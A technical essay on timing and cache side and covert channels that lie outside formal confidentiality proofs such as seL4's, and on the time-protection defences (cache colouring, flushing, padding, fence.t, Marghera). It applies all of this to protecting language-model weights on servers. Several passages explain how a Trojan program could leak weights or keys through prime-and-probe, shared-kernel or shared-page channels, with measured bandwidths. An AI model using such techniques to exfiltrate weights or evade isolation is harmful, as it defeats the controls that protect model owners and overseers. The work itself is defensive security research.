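# Timing and microarchitectural channels outside functional confidentiality proofs, and what they mean for model weights

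## What a noninterference proof covers and why time is missing from it

A timing channel carries information through when events happen or how long they take. If a server takes longer to answer when a secret number is large, anyone who can time the answers learns something about the number, even if it never appears in an answer. Computer scientists have written about such leaks since the early 1970s. They matter more now because one machine often runs programs for many customers, and some of the data on it is very valuable. One example is the weights of a large language model, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

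Researchers have proved mathematically that seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware), keeps secrets from programs that should not have them. A computer has checked every step of the proof. The property they proved is a form of noninterference that covers memory and system calls (the requests programs make to the kernel) but not time.

### Comparing two runs

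Noninterference means that an observer sees the same thing whatever the value of the secret. More exactly, a program is noninterfering if, for every two starting states that look the same to the observer and differ only in the secret, running the program from each produces final states that also look the same to the observer. The Harvard computer scientist Stephen Chong defines this in his lectures in terms of variables. If two starting states agree on every variable at or below the observer's security level, the final states must agree on those variables too. SRI, the research institute where much of the theory originated, uses security domains, which are groups of programs that a system must keep from leaking to other groups. One domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other domain later sees.

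Much depends on what "looks the same" means. The observation function is the part of the formal model that settles this: it takes a complete state of the machine and returns the part that the attacker can see. Write obs for this function and run(s) for the state in which the program ends when it starts from s. Noninterference is then the condition that, for all s and t,

if obs(s) = obs(t), then obs(run(s)) = obs(run(t)).

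Consider a three-line program in which h is a secret whole number, i is a private counter, and out is the only variable that the observer can read:

```
i := 0
while i < h do i := i + 1
out := 0
```

If obs returns the value of out, this program is noninterfering, because out ends at 0 for every h. But the loop runs h times. If each pass takes a nanosecond, the program takes three milliseconds when h is three million and seven when h is seven million, so an observer with a good clock can work out h almost directly. If obs returns the elapsed time as well as out, the program is no longer noninterfering. The proof for the first version of obs is still correct, but it covers only the value of out.

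The obvious remedy, always including time in obs, requires a model that gives each instruction a definite duration. Proofs about software rest on the usual description of a processor, the instruction-set architecture, which documents the processor's instructions and their effects but not their durations. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that this omission is deliberate, so a proof built on the description cannot rule out leaks through time.

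### Why refinement does not preserve secrecy

Another obstacle comes from the way people verify large programs. Reasoning about thousands of lines of C is slow, so verifiers write a shorter, more abstract specification, prove properties of that, and then prove refinement: that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. In symbols, an implementation C refines a specification A if, for every starting state s and every sequence of steps as,

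execution C s as ⊆ execution A s as,

where each side is the set of observable states that the system can reach.

This carries many properties down to the code. If no behaviour the specification allows overwrites a certain file, no behaviour of the implementation does either. Confidentiality may not carry over, because it concerns how behaviours compare across different secrets, and an implementation may choose among the permitted behaviours according to the secret. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, illustrate this with a random-number function that any program may call. Its specification requires only that it return some integer. An implementation that returns the value of a secret integer variable is therefore a valid refinement, but it reveals the secret to every caller. Morgan (2006) describes the same "refinement paradox"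 with a program that chooses v from a set of values, which can be refined in one step into a program that sets v to the hidden value h. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still calls the refinement of information-flow security an old and difficult task.

The seL4 researchers dealt with this by using a definition of security that allows no nondeterminism visible to user programs. Wherever the specification left a visible choice open, they had to write down how the kernel makes it. This took about 23 of the project's roughly 51 person-months, according to Murray, Matichuk and colleagues in *seL4* (2013). They judged the work worthwhile because it let them reason about 4,970 lines of specification instead of 8,830 lines of C, which they estimated cut the effort about tenfold.

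Timing cannot be handled the same way. It depends on microarchitectural state, the hardware state that affects speed but not results, such as cache contents and the records a processor uses to predict branches. A kernel developer can specify which free identifier the kernel will hand out next, but usually not which data a processor will evict from its cache, because manufacturers leave such details unspecified so that they can change them. Buckley and colleagues conclude that removing all observable nondeterminism is impossible for timing, and that even a complete hardware model would be far too complex for formal reasoning.

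### The 2013 seL4 theorem

Murray and colleagues proved a theorem about a machine divided into partitions, which are security domains in the sense above. A policy defines which partitions may send information to which others. Under the theorem, if two reachable states of the system agree on the scheduler's private data and on the contents of every partition that the policy allows to influence partition p during the next n steps, then p has the same contents after n steps from either state. They proved this by showing that after each single step, the contents of p depend only on p's previous contents, the scheduler and, where the policy permits the flow, the partition that was running.

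The observation function for p covers the memory that p can read and the kernel data that system calls reveal to it. Within those limits, the proof assumes that all user-level code is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the whole system's code and configuration but not the contents of other partitions.

Some of the leaks found during the proof surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it (an unforgeable token that grants access) disappears, so a partition that gave up its capability could learn whether another partition still held one. The researchers closed this channel by requiring the system, at start-up, to place a spare copy of each such capability where no partition can delete it. Later extensions of the proof raised similar problems. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors had to account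 for floating-point registers whose contents may persist when the processor switches programs (Barry, 2026). That proof is now complete, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

The 2013 model tracks time only in timer ticks. It represents interrupts, the signals devices send to interrupt the processor, as an endless stream of values, and each timer interrupt in the stream marks a tick. Every partition may observe how many ticks have passed, and a fixed schedule determines which partition runs during each tick. But the model merges everything a partition does between two ticks into one transition with no duration, so fast and slow memory accesses within a tick lead to the same state.

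The proof does not cover a real timing leak that occurs when a partition makes a system call just before its turn ends. The kernel handles the call with interrupts off, so the next partition starts late, after the call finishes or reaches a point where the kernel checks for interrupts. Murray and colleagues knew about this and suggested refusing system calls near the end of each turn, but left a general fix for later because the right trade-off with speed depends on the deployment.

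The theorem also excludes device interrupts. The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so the theorem assumes that only the timer interrupt is enabled. Device drivers must therefore poll their devices instead of waiting for interrupts.

The theorem assumes that no device uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor. This assumption is harder to meet on a machine that runs language models, because graphics processors use DMA. The operating-system vendor QNX lists them among its examples in *DMA device containment (smmuman)*. QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* explains that the processor's own memory-protection hardware cannot control these accesses, and *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (Haglund and Guanciale, 2022) warns that a badly configured DMA controller can leak sensitive data or overwrite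 critical memory. A separate unit called an IOMMU can restrict what memory a device reaches, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no verified configuration that takes one into account.

Leaving out timing narrows the theorem but leaves it true of the machine. An accelerator that uses DMA, however, violates one of the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem may not apply to the machine at all. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore calls for formal verification of the drivers for such devices. The same page states the assumption that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel, and adds, "We know this not to be the case."

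The proofs also make assumptions about the hardware, the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. Heiser notes that they still apply only to a single processor core. Code outside the proofs can contain ordinary bugs. Release 17.0.0 of seL4, in 2026, fixed issues in such code, including some that the AI company Anthropic had reported to the seL4 Foundation.

In 2013, Murray and colleagues argued that nobody could fully prevent timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one could do was reduce their bandwidth to suit the risks of a particular deployment. Some of them have since brought timing into the seL4 proof effort, which Heiser described in March 2026 as work in progress.

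### Storage and timing, side and covert

The vocabulary for these leaks goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program, and asked how that program could pass the data to its owner. It could write the data to a file, encode a few bits in the bill, or vary how heavily it used the machine so that another program running at the same time could detect the change in speed. Lampson pointed out that, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect can carry a message through such a noisy channel, although the data rate may be very low. Blocking these channels completely might take a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting their capacity instead.

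In present usage, a storage channel carries information through something the receiver reads, such as a file or a leftover register value. A timing channel requires the receiver to measure time. Buckley and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis by Wray, which found that the distinction depends more on how an attacker exploits a channel than on the channel itself. Still, the seL4 theorem broadly covers storage channels and leaves out timing channels.

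A side channel is an unintended leak, like the one from the loop above. A covert channel needs a Trojan, which is a program inside the protected area that signals on purpose, and a spy program outside to receive the signal. Many authors use "covert channel" for both kinds of leak. Covert channels are harder to defend against, because a Trojan can use whatever encoding works best. Buckley and colleagues argue that any complex program without a correctness proof may contain bugs that an attacker could use to create a Trojan, so it is not safe to assume that none are present. The Spectre attacks went further and assembled a Trojan from fragments of innocent code, which the processor executed speculatively, before it had established that they should run.

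The loop leaks because of its own algorithm, which no operating system could be expected to fix. Other leaks come from hardware that programs share. The standard example is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in blocks called lines. Reading data from the cache takes a few processor cycles, while fetching it from main memory can take hundreds.

An attack called prime-and-probe turns this difference into a message:

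1. The spy reads a large buffer of its own data until that data fills the cache. This is the "prime" step.
2. The Trojan runs and reads some memory of its own, which pushes some of the spy's lines out.
3. The spy reads its buffer again and times each access. A slow access means that the Trojan displaced that line.

Suppose the cache has 64 sets, and each memory address belongs to one set. The Trojan can then send any number from 0 to 63, which is six bits, by reading addresses in the set with that number. Without a Trojan, the same measurements work as a side channel, because the spy can tell from a slow access which part of memory the victim used. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) illustrates this step by step. Variants of the attack work on branch predictors and on the hardware that fetches data in advance. In every case, only the delays depend on the secret. The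 spy reads the same values from memory, so an observation function that returns memory contents gives the same output whatever the secret is.

### The weight server and four observers

A weight server is a machine that stores a model's weights and runs the model. The weights sit in the memory of one or more accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. An ordinary host processor receives requests, passes work to the accelerators and returns the outputs. The weights move from the host to the accelerators when the server loads a model, and inputs and outputs move between them for each request. Much of this traffic uses direct memory access (DMA), and accelerators may share the host's memory with other programs.

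The simplest form of noninterference is too strict for this server, because different weights usually give different outputs and the server has to return those outputs. A usable specification has to permit that flow of information and forbid all others. It also has to fix an observation function, and the right choice depends on who the observer is.

A remote client sends prompts over the network and sees the outputs and when they arrive. A specification that includes only the text of the outputs leaves out this timing information.

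A co-tenant is another customer's program running on the same physical machine. It may never see the model's outputs, but it can time its own work to detect when something else is using the cache or memory, as in a prime-and-probe attack. Verified kernels are moving towards this setting. The seL4 Foundation reports that the company Neutrality is building a cloud platform on seL4 with a mathematical proof of isolation between customers' workloads. If that proof rests on the same hardware model as seL4's, it will not cover what a co-tenant can learn from timing.

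A compromised program inside the server, by contrast, may already be able to read the weights, but it still has to get them out. It acts as the Trojan, and the client or the co-tenant can act as its receiver, for instance by recording small delays that the program adds to its replies. The observation function describes what the receiver can see, but the condition must now hold for any program that might run inside the server, including one written to violate it.

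Someone with physical access, such as a technician in the data centre, can measure power draw, temperature, sound or electromagnetic emissions. The seL4 threat model assumes a physically secured machine, and Buckley and colleagues also exclude physical channels because they generally require at least proximity. An operating system has little control over what a probe on a power cable picks up. To cover this observer, obs would have to return a trace of physical measurements, which neither the instruction set nor the kernel's specification describes.

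## Time protection in seL4 by flushing, partitioning and padding

Time protection is a set of operating-system mechanisms that stop one security domain's activity from affecting how fast another domain runs. In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues built such mechanisms into a research version of seL4 and measured what still leaked on an x86 and an Arm processor. They argue that the operating system must enforce time protection without help from the programs it runs, as it does with memory protection, because the program that handles the secret may itself be a Trojan.

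The system must partition hardware that two domains use at the same time, but if they take turns, it can instead reset the hardware at each switch between them. Ge and colleagues apply this rule to two cases. In the confinement case, a Trojan tries to signal to a spy, and the system lets only one domain run at a time because mainstream hardware cannot partition the bandwidth of the links between cores and memory. In the cloud case, different customers' virtual machines run at the same time on different cores, and the system tries to stop side channels between them. It does not try to stop covert channels, since a customer's virtual machine can communicate with the outside world anyway.

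The confinement case covers a compromised program inside a weight server, and the cloud case covers a curious co-tenant. Neither case covers a compromised program that signals to a co-tenant on another core by varying its use of memory bandwidth.

### Measuring a channel

Ge and colleagues measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits that the receiver learns from each symbol the sender sends. In a cache attack, the symbol x might be the number of cache sets that the Trojan touches, and y the time that the spy then needs to read its own buffer. Writing p for probabilities and probability densities, the mutual information is

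M = Σₓ p(x) ∫ p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] dy.

If the time does not depend on the symbol, p(y|x) equals p(y), so every logarithm is zero and M is zero. If the sender uses four equally likely symbols and the time always reveals which one was sent, M is 2 bits.

To estimate M, they sent a large number of symbols, recorded the times, and fitted a smooth probability curve to the times for each symbol. A finite sample usually gives an M a little above zero even when no channel exists. They therefore shuffled the times at random among the symbols, which destroys any real link between symbol and time, and calculated M again. From 100 shuffles they derived M₀, the upper end of the range that chance alone would produce at 95% confidence. An M above M₀ indicates a leak, unless both are below 1 millibit (a thousandth of a bit), the resolution of their tool.

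A test like this can find a channel but cannot prove that none exists. It also covers only the encodings the experimenters tried, which were mostly simple. Noninterference with time in the observation function is a much stronger condition, since it would require M to be zero for every possible encoding.

### Colouring the outer caches

Each processor core has its own small level-1 (L1) caches, backed by larger caches, the outermost of which the cores usually share. Emptying all of these at every switch would be slow. Ge and colleagues put the worst-case time, including the time a program needs to refill the caches, at 520 microseconds on their x86 machine and 1,150 on their Arm machine. Emptying the caches at each switch also would not stop a spy running on another core at the same time.

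Page colouring divides the outer caches instead. An operating system hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB, and a cache uses some of the bits of an address to choose the set where the data will go. In a large cache, some of those bits are part of the page number. The operating system therefore controls them when it decides which physical page a program gets. Pages that differ in these bits have different colours, and their data can never compete for the same cache sets. A cache of size S, with w lines in each set and pages of size P, has

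S / (w × P)

colours. The L2 cache of the x86 processor holds 256 KiB with eight lines per set, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. If one domain gets four of them and another domain gets the other four, neither can push the other's data out.

Ge and colleagues repeated a known attack on the encryption program GnuPG, with and without cache colouring. The victim repeatedly decrypted a file on one core while a spy on another core probed the shared cache. GnuPG calls a squaring function as it works through the secret key. Without colouring, each call touched a cache set the spy was watching, and a long gap between calls meant a one in the key while a short gap meant a zero. With colouring, the spy could no longer detect any activity by the victim.

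Besides leaving each domain with a smaller cache, colouring prevents domains from sharing physical pages, even for identical read-only code, so the whole system needs more memory. Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *Bespoke Cache Enclaves*, point out that colouring also ties each domain's share of the cache to its share of main memory. If one domain needs 90% of the memory, perhaps to hold a model's weights, it also takes about 90% of the cache, whether or not it benefits.

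Large pages are another difficulty for colouring. Programs with a lot of data often use 2 MiB pages because they make address translation faster, but when P is 2 MiB, the formula gives less than one colour for every cache in these experiments. *Colored Huge Pages* (Kostas, Gizopoulos and Karakostas, 2026) proposes combining hardware and software to make large pages and colouring work together.

### A separate kernel for each domain

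Colouring the memory of user programs still leaves them sharing the kernel, and Ge and colleagues showed that this is enough for a covert channel. Their Trojan sent one of four symbols by making one of three system calls or doing nothing. Each call ran different kernel code and so touched different cache sets, and a spy taking turns on the same core timed its own accesses to those sets. The channel carried 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second.

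At that speed, a Trojan could send a 256-bit encryption key in under a second, but would need about 90 years to send the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. The slow rate offers less protection if that key encrypts the stored weights. The experimenters had not tried to make the channel fast, so higher rates may be possible.

Their remedy was to give each domain its own copy of the kernel. seL4 makes this easier than most systems would, because it never allocates memory for itself after start-up. A program that creates a new thread, for example, has to supply the memory for the kernel's records about that thread, so colouring the program's memory colours those records too. A new operation, kernel clone, copies the rest of the kernel (its code, stack and global data) into memory that a user program supplies.

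The first program to run after start-up uses this operation to set up the machine. It sorts the free memory into pools by colour, clones a kernel into each pool, and starts a process there. It can withhold the right to clone from every other program. Ge and colleagues considered fixing the separate kernels in the boot image, but then each change of security policy would have required a change to the kernel, and a cloud operator would have been limited to a fixed number of domains.

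Cloning a kernel took 79 microseconds on x86, less than a third of the time Linux needed to create a process on the same machine. With cloned kernels, the measured channel fell from 0.79 bits to 0.6 millibits, too small for the tool to distinguish from zero.

The kernels still share about 9.5 KiB of data per core, such as the scheduler's queues and the interrupt tables, because they need it to hand over the processor. The researchers checked that the cache lines holding this data contain no private user information, and that the kernel does not use such information to locate them.

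### Switching domains

When a domain's turn ends, the timer interrupts the processor and the kernel does the following:

1. It handles the timer tick as usual and masks all other interrupts.
2. It switches to the next domain's stack and thread, and thereby to that domain's kernel.
3. It unmasks the interrupts that belong to the new domain.
4. It flushes the microarchitectural state on the core.
5. It reads all the data that the kernels share, so that this data is in the L1 cache.
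6. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
7. It sets the timer for the next turn and lets the new domain run.

The masking prevents a Trojan from signalling with interrupts. When Ge and colleagues tested a system without it, their Trojan set a timer to go off during the spy's turn, and the spy gained 0.9 bits per turn from the timing of the interruption. The 2013 theorem had ruled out device interrupts, but assigning them to domains lets drivers use them again, according to the seL4 group's project page (Trustworthy Systems, *Time Protection*).

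Flushing is necessary because colouring cannot partition the state inside a core. The x86 processor's L1 data cache holds 32 KiB with eight lines per set, so the formula gives a single colour. The core also holds branch predictors and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations. The next domain could probe any of these that the kernel did not flush. Without protection, a channel through the L1 data cache alone carried 4 bits per symbol on x86.

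The kernels have 9.5 KiB of data in common. Whether this data is in the cache depends on what ran before, and that would affect how long the kernel takes to return to the user program. Reading all of the shared data into the cache every time removes this difference.

The wait in step 6 is the padding. Without it, the earlier steps would leak information, because how long they take depends on what the previous domain did. When a program changes data in the L1 cache, the processor may not copy the change to main memory until later. A flush has to write all such changes back, so it takes longer when there are more of them. A Trojan can therefore control the length of the flush by changing more or fewer cache lines before its turn ends, and the next domain can use a clock to measure how long it was away. This channel carried 1.4 bits per symbol on the Arm machine and 8.4 millibits per symbol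 on x86.

Padding hides all such differences because the kernel measures the padded time from the timer interrupt, not from the start of the flush. This also hides the delay from a late system call, which Murray and colleagues left unresolved in 2013. Step 5 has to come before the wait because the time needed to load the shared data also varies.

Padding works only if the wait is at least as long as the slowest possible switch. If a switch overruns, the next domain starts late and can observe the delay. Ge and colleagues therefore say that choosing a safe value requires analysing the worst-case execution time. In their test of the flush channel, they used about 59 microseconds on x86 and 63 on Arm. They let an authorised program set the value because some policies need no padding in one direction. For instance, a system that permits information to flow from unclassified to secret domains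 need not hide an unclassified domain's behaviour from a secret one.

With padding, the x86 flush channel fell below the tool's resolution. One of the two Arm measurements was 210 millibits, which passes the test because it is below the M₀ of 237. But the measurement was so noisy that a channel of a tenth of a bit might also have passed.

### What software could not reset

The x86 machine had an Intel Core i7-4770 from 2013, and the Arm machine had a Cortex-A9, which was already dated in 2019. The table gives the mutual information, in millibits per symbol, that Ge and colleagues measured between two domains taking turns on one core. M₀ is in brackets.

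| Shared state | x86, unprotected | x86, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
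| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | not listed | not listed |

The x86 L2 cache is the only clear failure. When the researchers switched off the data prefetcher, which fetches data it predicts a program will need, the leak fell from 50.5 to 6.4 millibits. They think the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which they could not switch off. A prefetcher bases its predictions on recent accesses, and the kernel had no practical way to clear that history.

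Flushing was awkward on x86 even where it worked. The processor had no usable instruction for flushing only the L1 caches, so the kernel displaced their contents by reading through one buffer and jumping through another. Intel does not document which line the processor will evict, so this method relies on guesses, and Ge and colleagues call it "a brittle and potentially incomplete mechanism".

The group had earlier found a worse problem in recent Arm cores that execute instructions out of order. These cores hold state that no documented operation can clear, which leaves high-bandwidth channels open. Intel added a branch-predictor flush to existing chips through a microcode update, but Arm processors do not use microcode in this way, so existing ones may be impossible to fix.

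The researchers concluded that software needs a new contract with hardware that lets an operating system flush or partition every shared resource. A graphics processor that runs models for several domains would have to meet the same condition.

Where the mechanisms worked, they added little overhead. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on either machine, before padding. That is 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, compared with 3 or 4% for flushing every cache. With half of the cache's colours and full padding, programs from Splash-2, an old set of scientific benchmarks, slowed down by an average of 3.4% on x86 and 1.1% on Arm, and at worst by 11% and 7%. Sending messages between programs became 13 to 15% slower on Arm, because cloned kernels compete for space in that chip's small TLB.

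### Resetting a core with fence.t

Researchers at ETH Zurich worked with the seL4 group to supply the missing hardware support on RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can extend. They added an instruction called fence.t, short for temporal fence, which the kernel executes at a domain switch to clear the state on the core.

Their first report, *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020), found the same kinds of channel on a simple RISC-V core that others had found on x86 and Arm. Existing instructions were slow and mostly failed to close the channels. Clearing the bit that marks each cache line as valid, which makes the cache appear empty, was not enough either. A complete reset of the core's state brought every channel well below what the researchers could measure.

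The complete reset took about 320 cycles, which would be 0.03% of processor time at a thousand switches per second on a 1 GHz core. The researchers called the extra chip area and power insignificant and saw "no good reason" to leave the instruction out of the architecture.

Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, compared three ways of building fence.t into CVA6, an open-source in-order core, and ran seL4 on it. Their version of fence.t also guarantees that switch time does not depend on what ran before, which helps with the problem that padding solves.

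Faster processors are harder to reset because they execute instructions out of order and keep far more state in many more places. For these processors, *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) proposed a variant in which software does part of the reset using mechanisms the processor already has. On OpenC910, an out-of-order RISC-V core, the variant closed the timing channels, reduced performance by 1.0% and needed negligible extra hardware.

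A RISC-V task group is considering adding fence.t to the standard instruction set, according to Trustworthy Systems, and the Munich company PlanV is to formally verify the hardware implementation. Servers with x86 or Arm processors will not benefit unless the manufacturers add something equivalent.

### Sending data one way

The mechanisms above isolate domains completely, but most systems need to pass some data between them. Suppose a weight server receives prompts in a front domain and runs the model in a separate model domain. Prompts may go from the front domain to the model domain, but only the model's outputs may come back, through a separate, controlled route. An obvious way to pass the prompts is a shared page of memory that the front domain can write and the model domain can only read.

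*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, seL4 Summit, September 2026) explains that a domain can leak information just by reading a shared page. The model domain's reads bring data into the L2 cache and may push other lines out, so the front domain can use prime-and-probe to learn which parts of the page the model domain read. Flushing the L1 cache does not remove these traces from the L2 cache, and colouring does not help because both domains use the same page, which has only one colour. A Trojan in the model domain can therefore send weights back to the front domain by choosing how many lines to read.

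Varun Sethu, a student in the seL4 group, tested several remedies in a 2025 thesis, whose results Sison presented. The one that worked avoids shared memory by giving each domain its own buffer and having the kernel copy data between them when it switches domains. The spy's timings then showed no correlation with what the Trojan had read. The overhead was about 19 to 34% per page, roughly the worst-case time of the copy. That would probably be acceptable on a weight server for text prompts, which often fit on a page or two, but less so for large transfers.

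Sethu also tried reserving some colours for shared memory, so that reading shared memory could not evict either domain's private data. This wastes cache space, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours. One domain can still use the reserved part of the cache to find out which lines the other read, so the kernel has to reset that part at each switch.

Without an instruction to flush just that part, the kernel can try to bring it into a known state by reading the whole shared buffer, as Ge's kernel does with its 9.5 KiB of shared data. Sethu found that this still leaks when the buffer exceeds the number of lines in a cache set, because the cache then evicts lines in a way that looks random to software. Verifying the method would also require knowing the manufacturer's eviction rule.

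The group has since turned to a RISC-V platform called Cheshire, whose last-level cache has hardware partitions that software can resize and flush one at a time. In September 2026 they were still adding the padding that such a flush needs and had not yet verified the result. Their proof of time protection for fully isolated domains was also unfinished.

### Partitioning a cloud processor

Microsoft Research has applied similar ideas to a commercial server chip. *Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* (Volos, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) describes Marghera, a system that protects virtual machines from side-channel attacks by other virtual machines on the same server. The team built it into Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, and tested it on an AMD EPYC 7543P.

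The cores of this processor sit on several small chips, or chiplets, and each group of cores has its own L3 cache. Fournet (2024) explains in *Confidential Computing* that giving a virtual machine whole chiplets stops leaks through the L3 cache. But the chiplets still share a directory that keeps their caches consistent, and an attacker can exploit it much like a cache. The virtual machines also share banks of main memory.

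Marghera colours memory to divide these resources too. This is harder than colouring one cache, because the directory, the caches and the memory banks each use a different function to map addresses to locations. Volos and colleagues had to reverse-engineer these functions. A good colouring must separate everything that two virtual machines share, but should not split a cache that one machine already has to itself, since that would only slow that machine down. The functions are linear because they combine address bits by exclusive-or. *Gaussian Elimination of Side-channels*, by Hofmann, Fournet and colleagues, therefore uses linear algebra to find suitable colourings.

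Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* reports an overhead below 2% when each chiplet had its own memory channel, and up to 4% when the system coloured 2 MB pages instead. Colouring can therefore work with large pages, which still leave some colours if the hardware chooses locations using enough of the address bits above the page offset.

To protect the state inside each core, Hyper-V relies on HyperClear, an existing defence that controls which virtual machines run on a core and flushes the core's state. This resembles the domain switch in seL4, but Marghera targets side channels between virtual machines that run at the same time, whereas seL4's padding is meant to stop a Trojan from signalling to whatever runs next. A weight server with co-tenants and possibly compromised software would need both kinds of protection.

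Microsoft's tests showed that Marghera closed every side channel the team had identified, but the team may not have identified them all. Microsoft says that reverse engineering is incomplete and would not scale to the many kinds of processor in a cloud. The company is working with manufacturers so that future processors will give the hypervisor information on how to divide their shared resources.

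## Proving that time protection works

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) argues that researchers could prove the absence of microarchitectural timing channels, even though nobody can predict exactly how long an instruction will take on a modern processor.

### Treating time as storage

If the operating system partitions or resets all the hardware that domains share, a proof only has to show which hardware state each delay depends on and that no other domain can influence that state. It does not have to predict how long any delay will be.

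Heiser and colleagues proposed adding two things to the model of the machine: an abstract description of the microarchitectural state, and a clock. If m is the part of that state that an instruction uses, the instruction moves the clock forward by

f(m),

where f is a fixed function that the model leaves unspecified. The proof has to hold for every possible f, whether a cache miss costs ten cycles or three hundred. This is feasible because equal inputs to f give equal outputs. If m is the same for every value of the secret, the elapsed time is the same too. The clock reading is then one more number in the machine's state, and the observation function can return it along with the contents of memory. Timing channels become storage channels, for which the seL4 researchers already had a proof method.

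The argument then covers each kind of step a domain can take. The duration of an ordinary instruction depends on the cache sets that hold the instruction and its data. Both lie in the domain's own memory, so colouring or flushing keeps other domains from affecting those sets. The duration of a system call also depends on the kernel's code and data, but each domain has its own copy of the kernel, and the kernel must access the little data that remains shared in a way that reveals nothing. Finally, a timer interrupt starts a domain switch, which padding extends to a fixed length. Verifying the padding only requires comparing clock readings.

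All of this assumes that the hardware has mechanisms for partitioning and resetting its state, that they work correctly, and that they cover all the state that affects timing. The x86 and Arm chips measured in 2019 did not meet the last condition.

### Why nobody can write down the exact accesses

The value of m depends on the trace, which is the whole sequence of earlier memory accesses. Suppose a cache set has room for two lines and always evicts the one used least recently. Reading x, y and z in that order leaves y and z in the set, while reading z, y and x leaves y and x. Comparing two runs exactly would therefore require the exact trace of each.

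Those traces are not available because compilers and out-of-order processors reorder memory accesses, and unpublished eviction rules decide which accesses reach the outer caches. Buckley and colleagues call this the unknown-trace problem.

The researchers replaced the trace with a touched-address set, an over-estimate of the memory locations that a domain's execution may access. If the kernel reads one field of an object, the set contains the whole object, and if it looks up one entry in a table, the set may contain every object in the table. The proof then covers every sequence of reads, writes and cache flushes that stays inside the set, including the one the processor actually performs. If a compiler reorders the accesses, the proof already covers the new sequence, so the researchers expect the result to survive refinement.

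The set has to satisfy an invariant, meaning a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Write TA for the touched-address set, phys(TA) for the physical addresses it corresponds to, and P(d) for the physical memory that belongs to the running domain d. The invariant is

phys(TA) ⊆ P(d).

The theorem of Buckley and colleagues has two conditions. The kernel must satisfy noninterference with an observation function that also returns the touched-address set, and each of its operations must either satisfy the invariant or be a correctly implemented domain switch. If both conditions hold, the kernel still satisfies noninterference when the observation function also returns the microarchitectural state that the running domain can observe. That state includes everything on the core, the domain's own partition of the outer caches, any part of those caches that the kernel's shared data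 can affect, and the exact time.

The theorem guarantees that the hardware state a spy can reach holds no secrets while the spy runs, so no way of measuring that state can reveal one. The model therefore includes no spy that takes measurements.

### An example with eight addresses

An example machine has eight memory addresses, 0 to 7, and an outer cache with four sets, where address a belongs to set a mod 4. Domain A owns addresses 0, 1, 4 and 5, which use sets 0 and 1. Domain B owns addresses 2, 3, 6 and 7, which use sets 2 and 3. B holds a secret bit h and makes a system call. The kernel reads an object at address 2 and then follows a reference in it, to address 3 if h is 0 and to address 6 if h is 1.

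The touched-address set is {2, 3, 6}, which lies inside B's partition. The kernel then switches to A and pads the switch until the clock reads 1,000.

| | h = 0 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the kernel reads for B | 2, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Cache sets 2 and 3 (B's) | 2 in set 2, 3 in set 3 | 2 and 6 in set 2 |
| Cache sets 0 and 1 (A's) | unchanged | unchanged |
| On-core state after the switch | reset | reset |
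| Clock when A starts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two runs differ only in sets 2 and 3, which A cannot observe. The duration of A's next access depends only on sets 0 and 1 and the on-core state, so it is the same in both runs. Reading the addresses in another order, or reading all three, would not change this.

Suppose instead that the object at address 2 refers to address 5 rather than 6. The touched-address set becomes {2, 3, 5} and the invariant fails, because 5 belongs to A. This leak is real because, when h is 1, the kernel brings address 5 into set 1, where it may displace A's copy of address 1. A can then learn h by timing a read of address 1. The invariant would also fail if the kernel never read address 5 and the touched-address set included it only through over-estimation, so the method can reject a safe kernel.

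B must not learn about A either. While B runs, the order of its accesses may depend on its own secrets but not on the contents of sets 0 and 1. A cache that used one counter for all its sets to choose which line to evict could break this rule. A's cache misses would advance the counter and change which of B's lines the cache evicted later.

### What the hardware must guarantee

The theorem applies to a machine that meets these conditions:

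- The kernel can either reset or partition every piece of state that affects timing.
- A reset returns all on-core state to a fixed value. Its duration depends only on the on-core state and has a known upper limit.
- The time that an outer cache takes to supply an address depends only on the addresses that compete for the same cache space.
- The processor's accesses stay inside the touched-address set, and their order does not depend on another domain's partition.
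- The kernel can wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.
- Any system call or interrupt that could delay the switch has a known maximum duration.

The RISC-V core CVA6 with the fence.t instruction provides the reset and the wait. Showing that a processor confines its accesses in the required way takes proofs about the processor itself. The theorem would not cover a speculative read outside the touched-address set.

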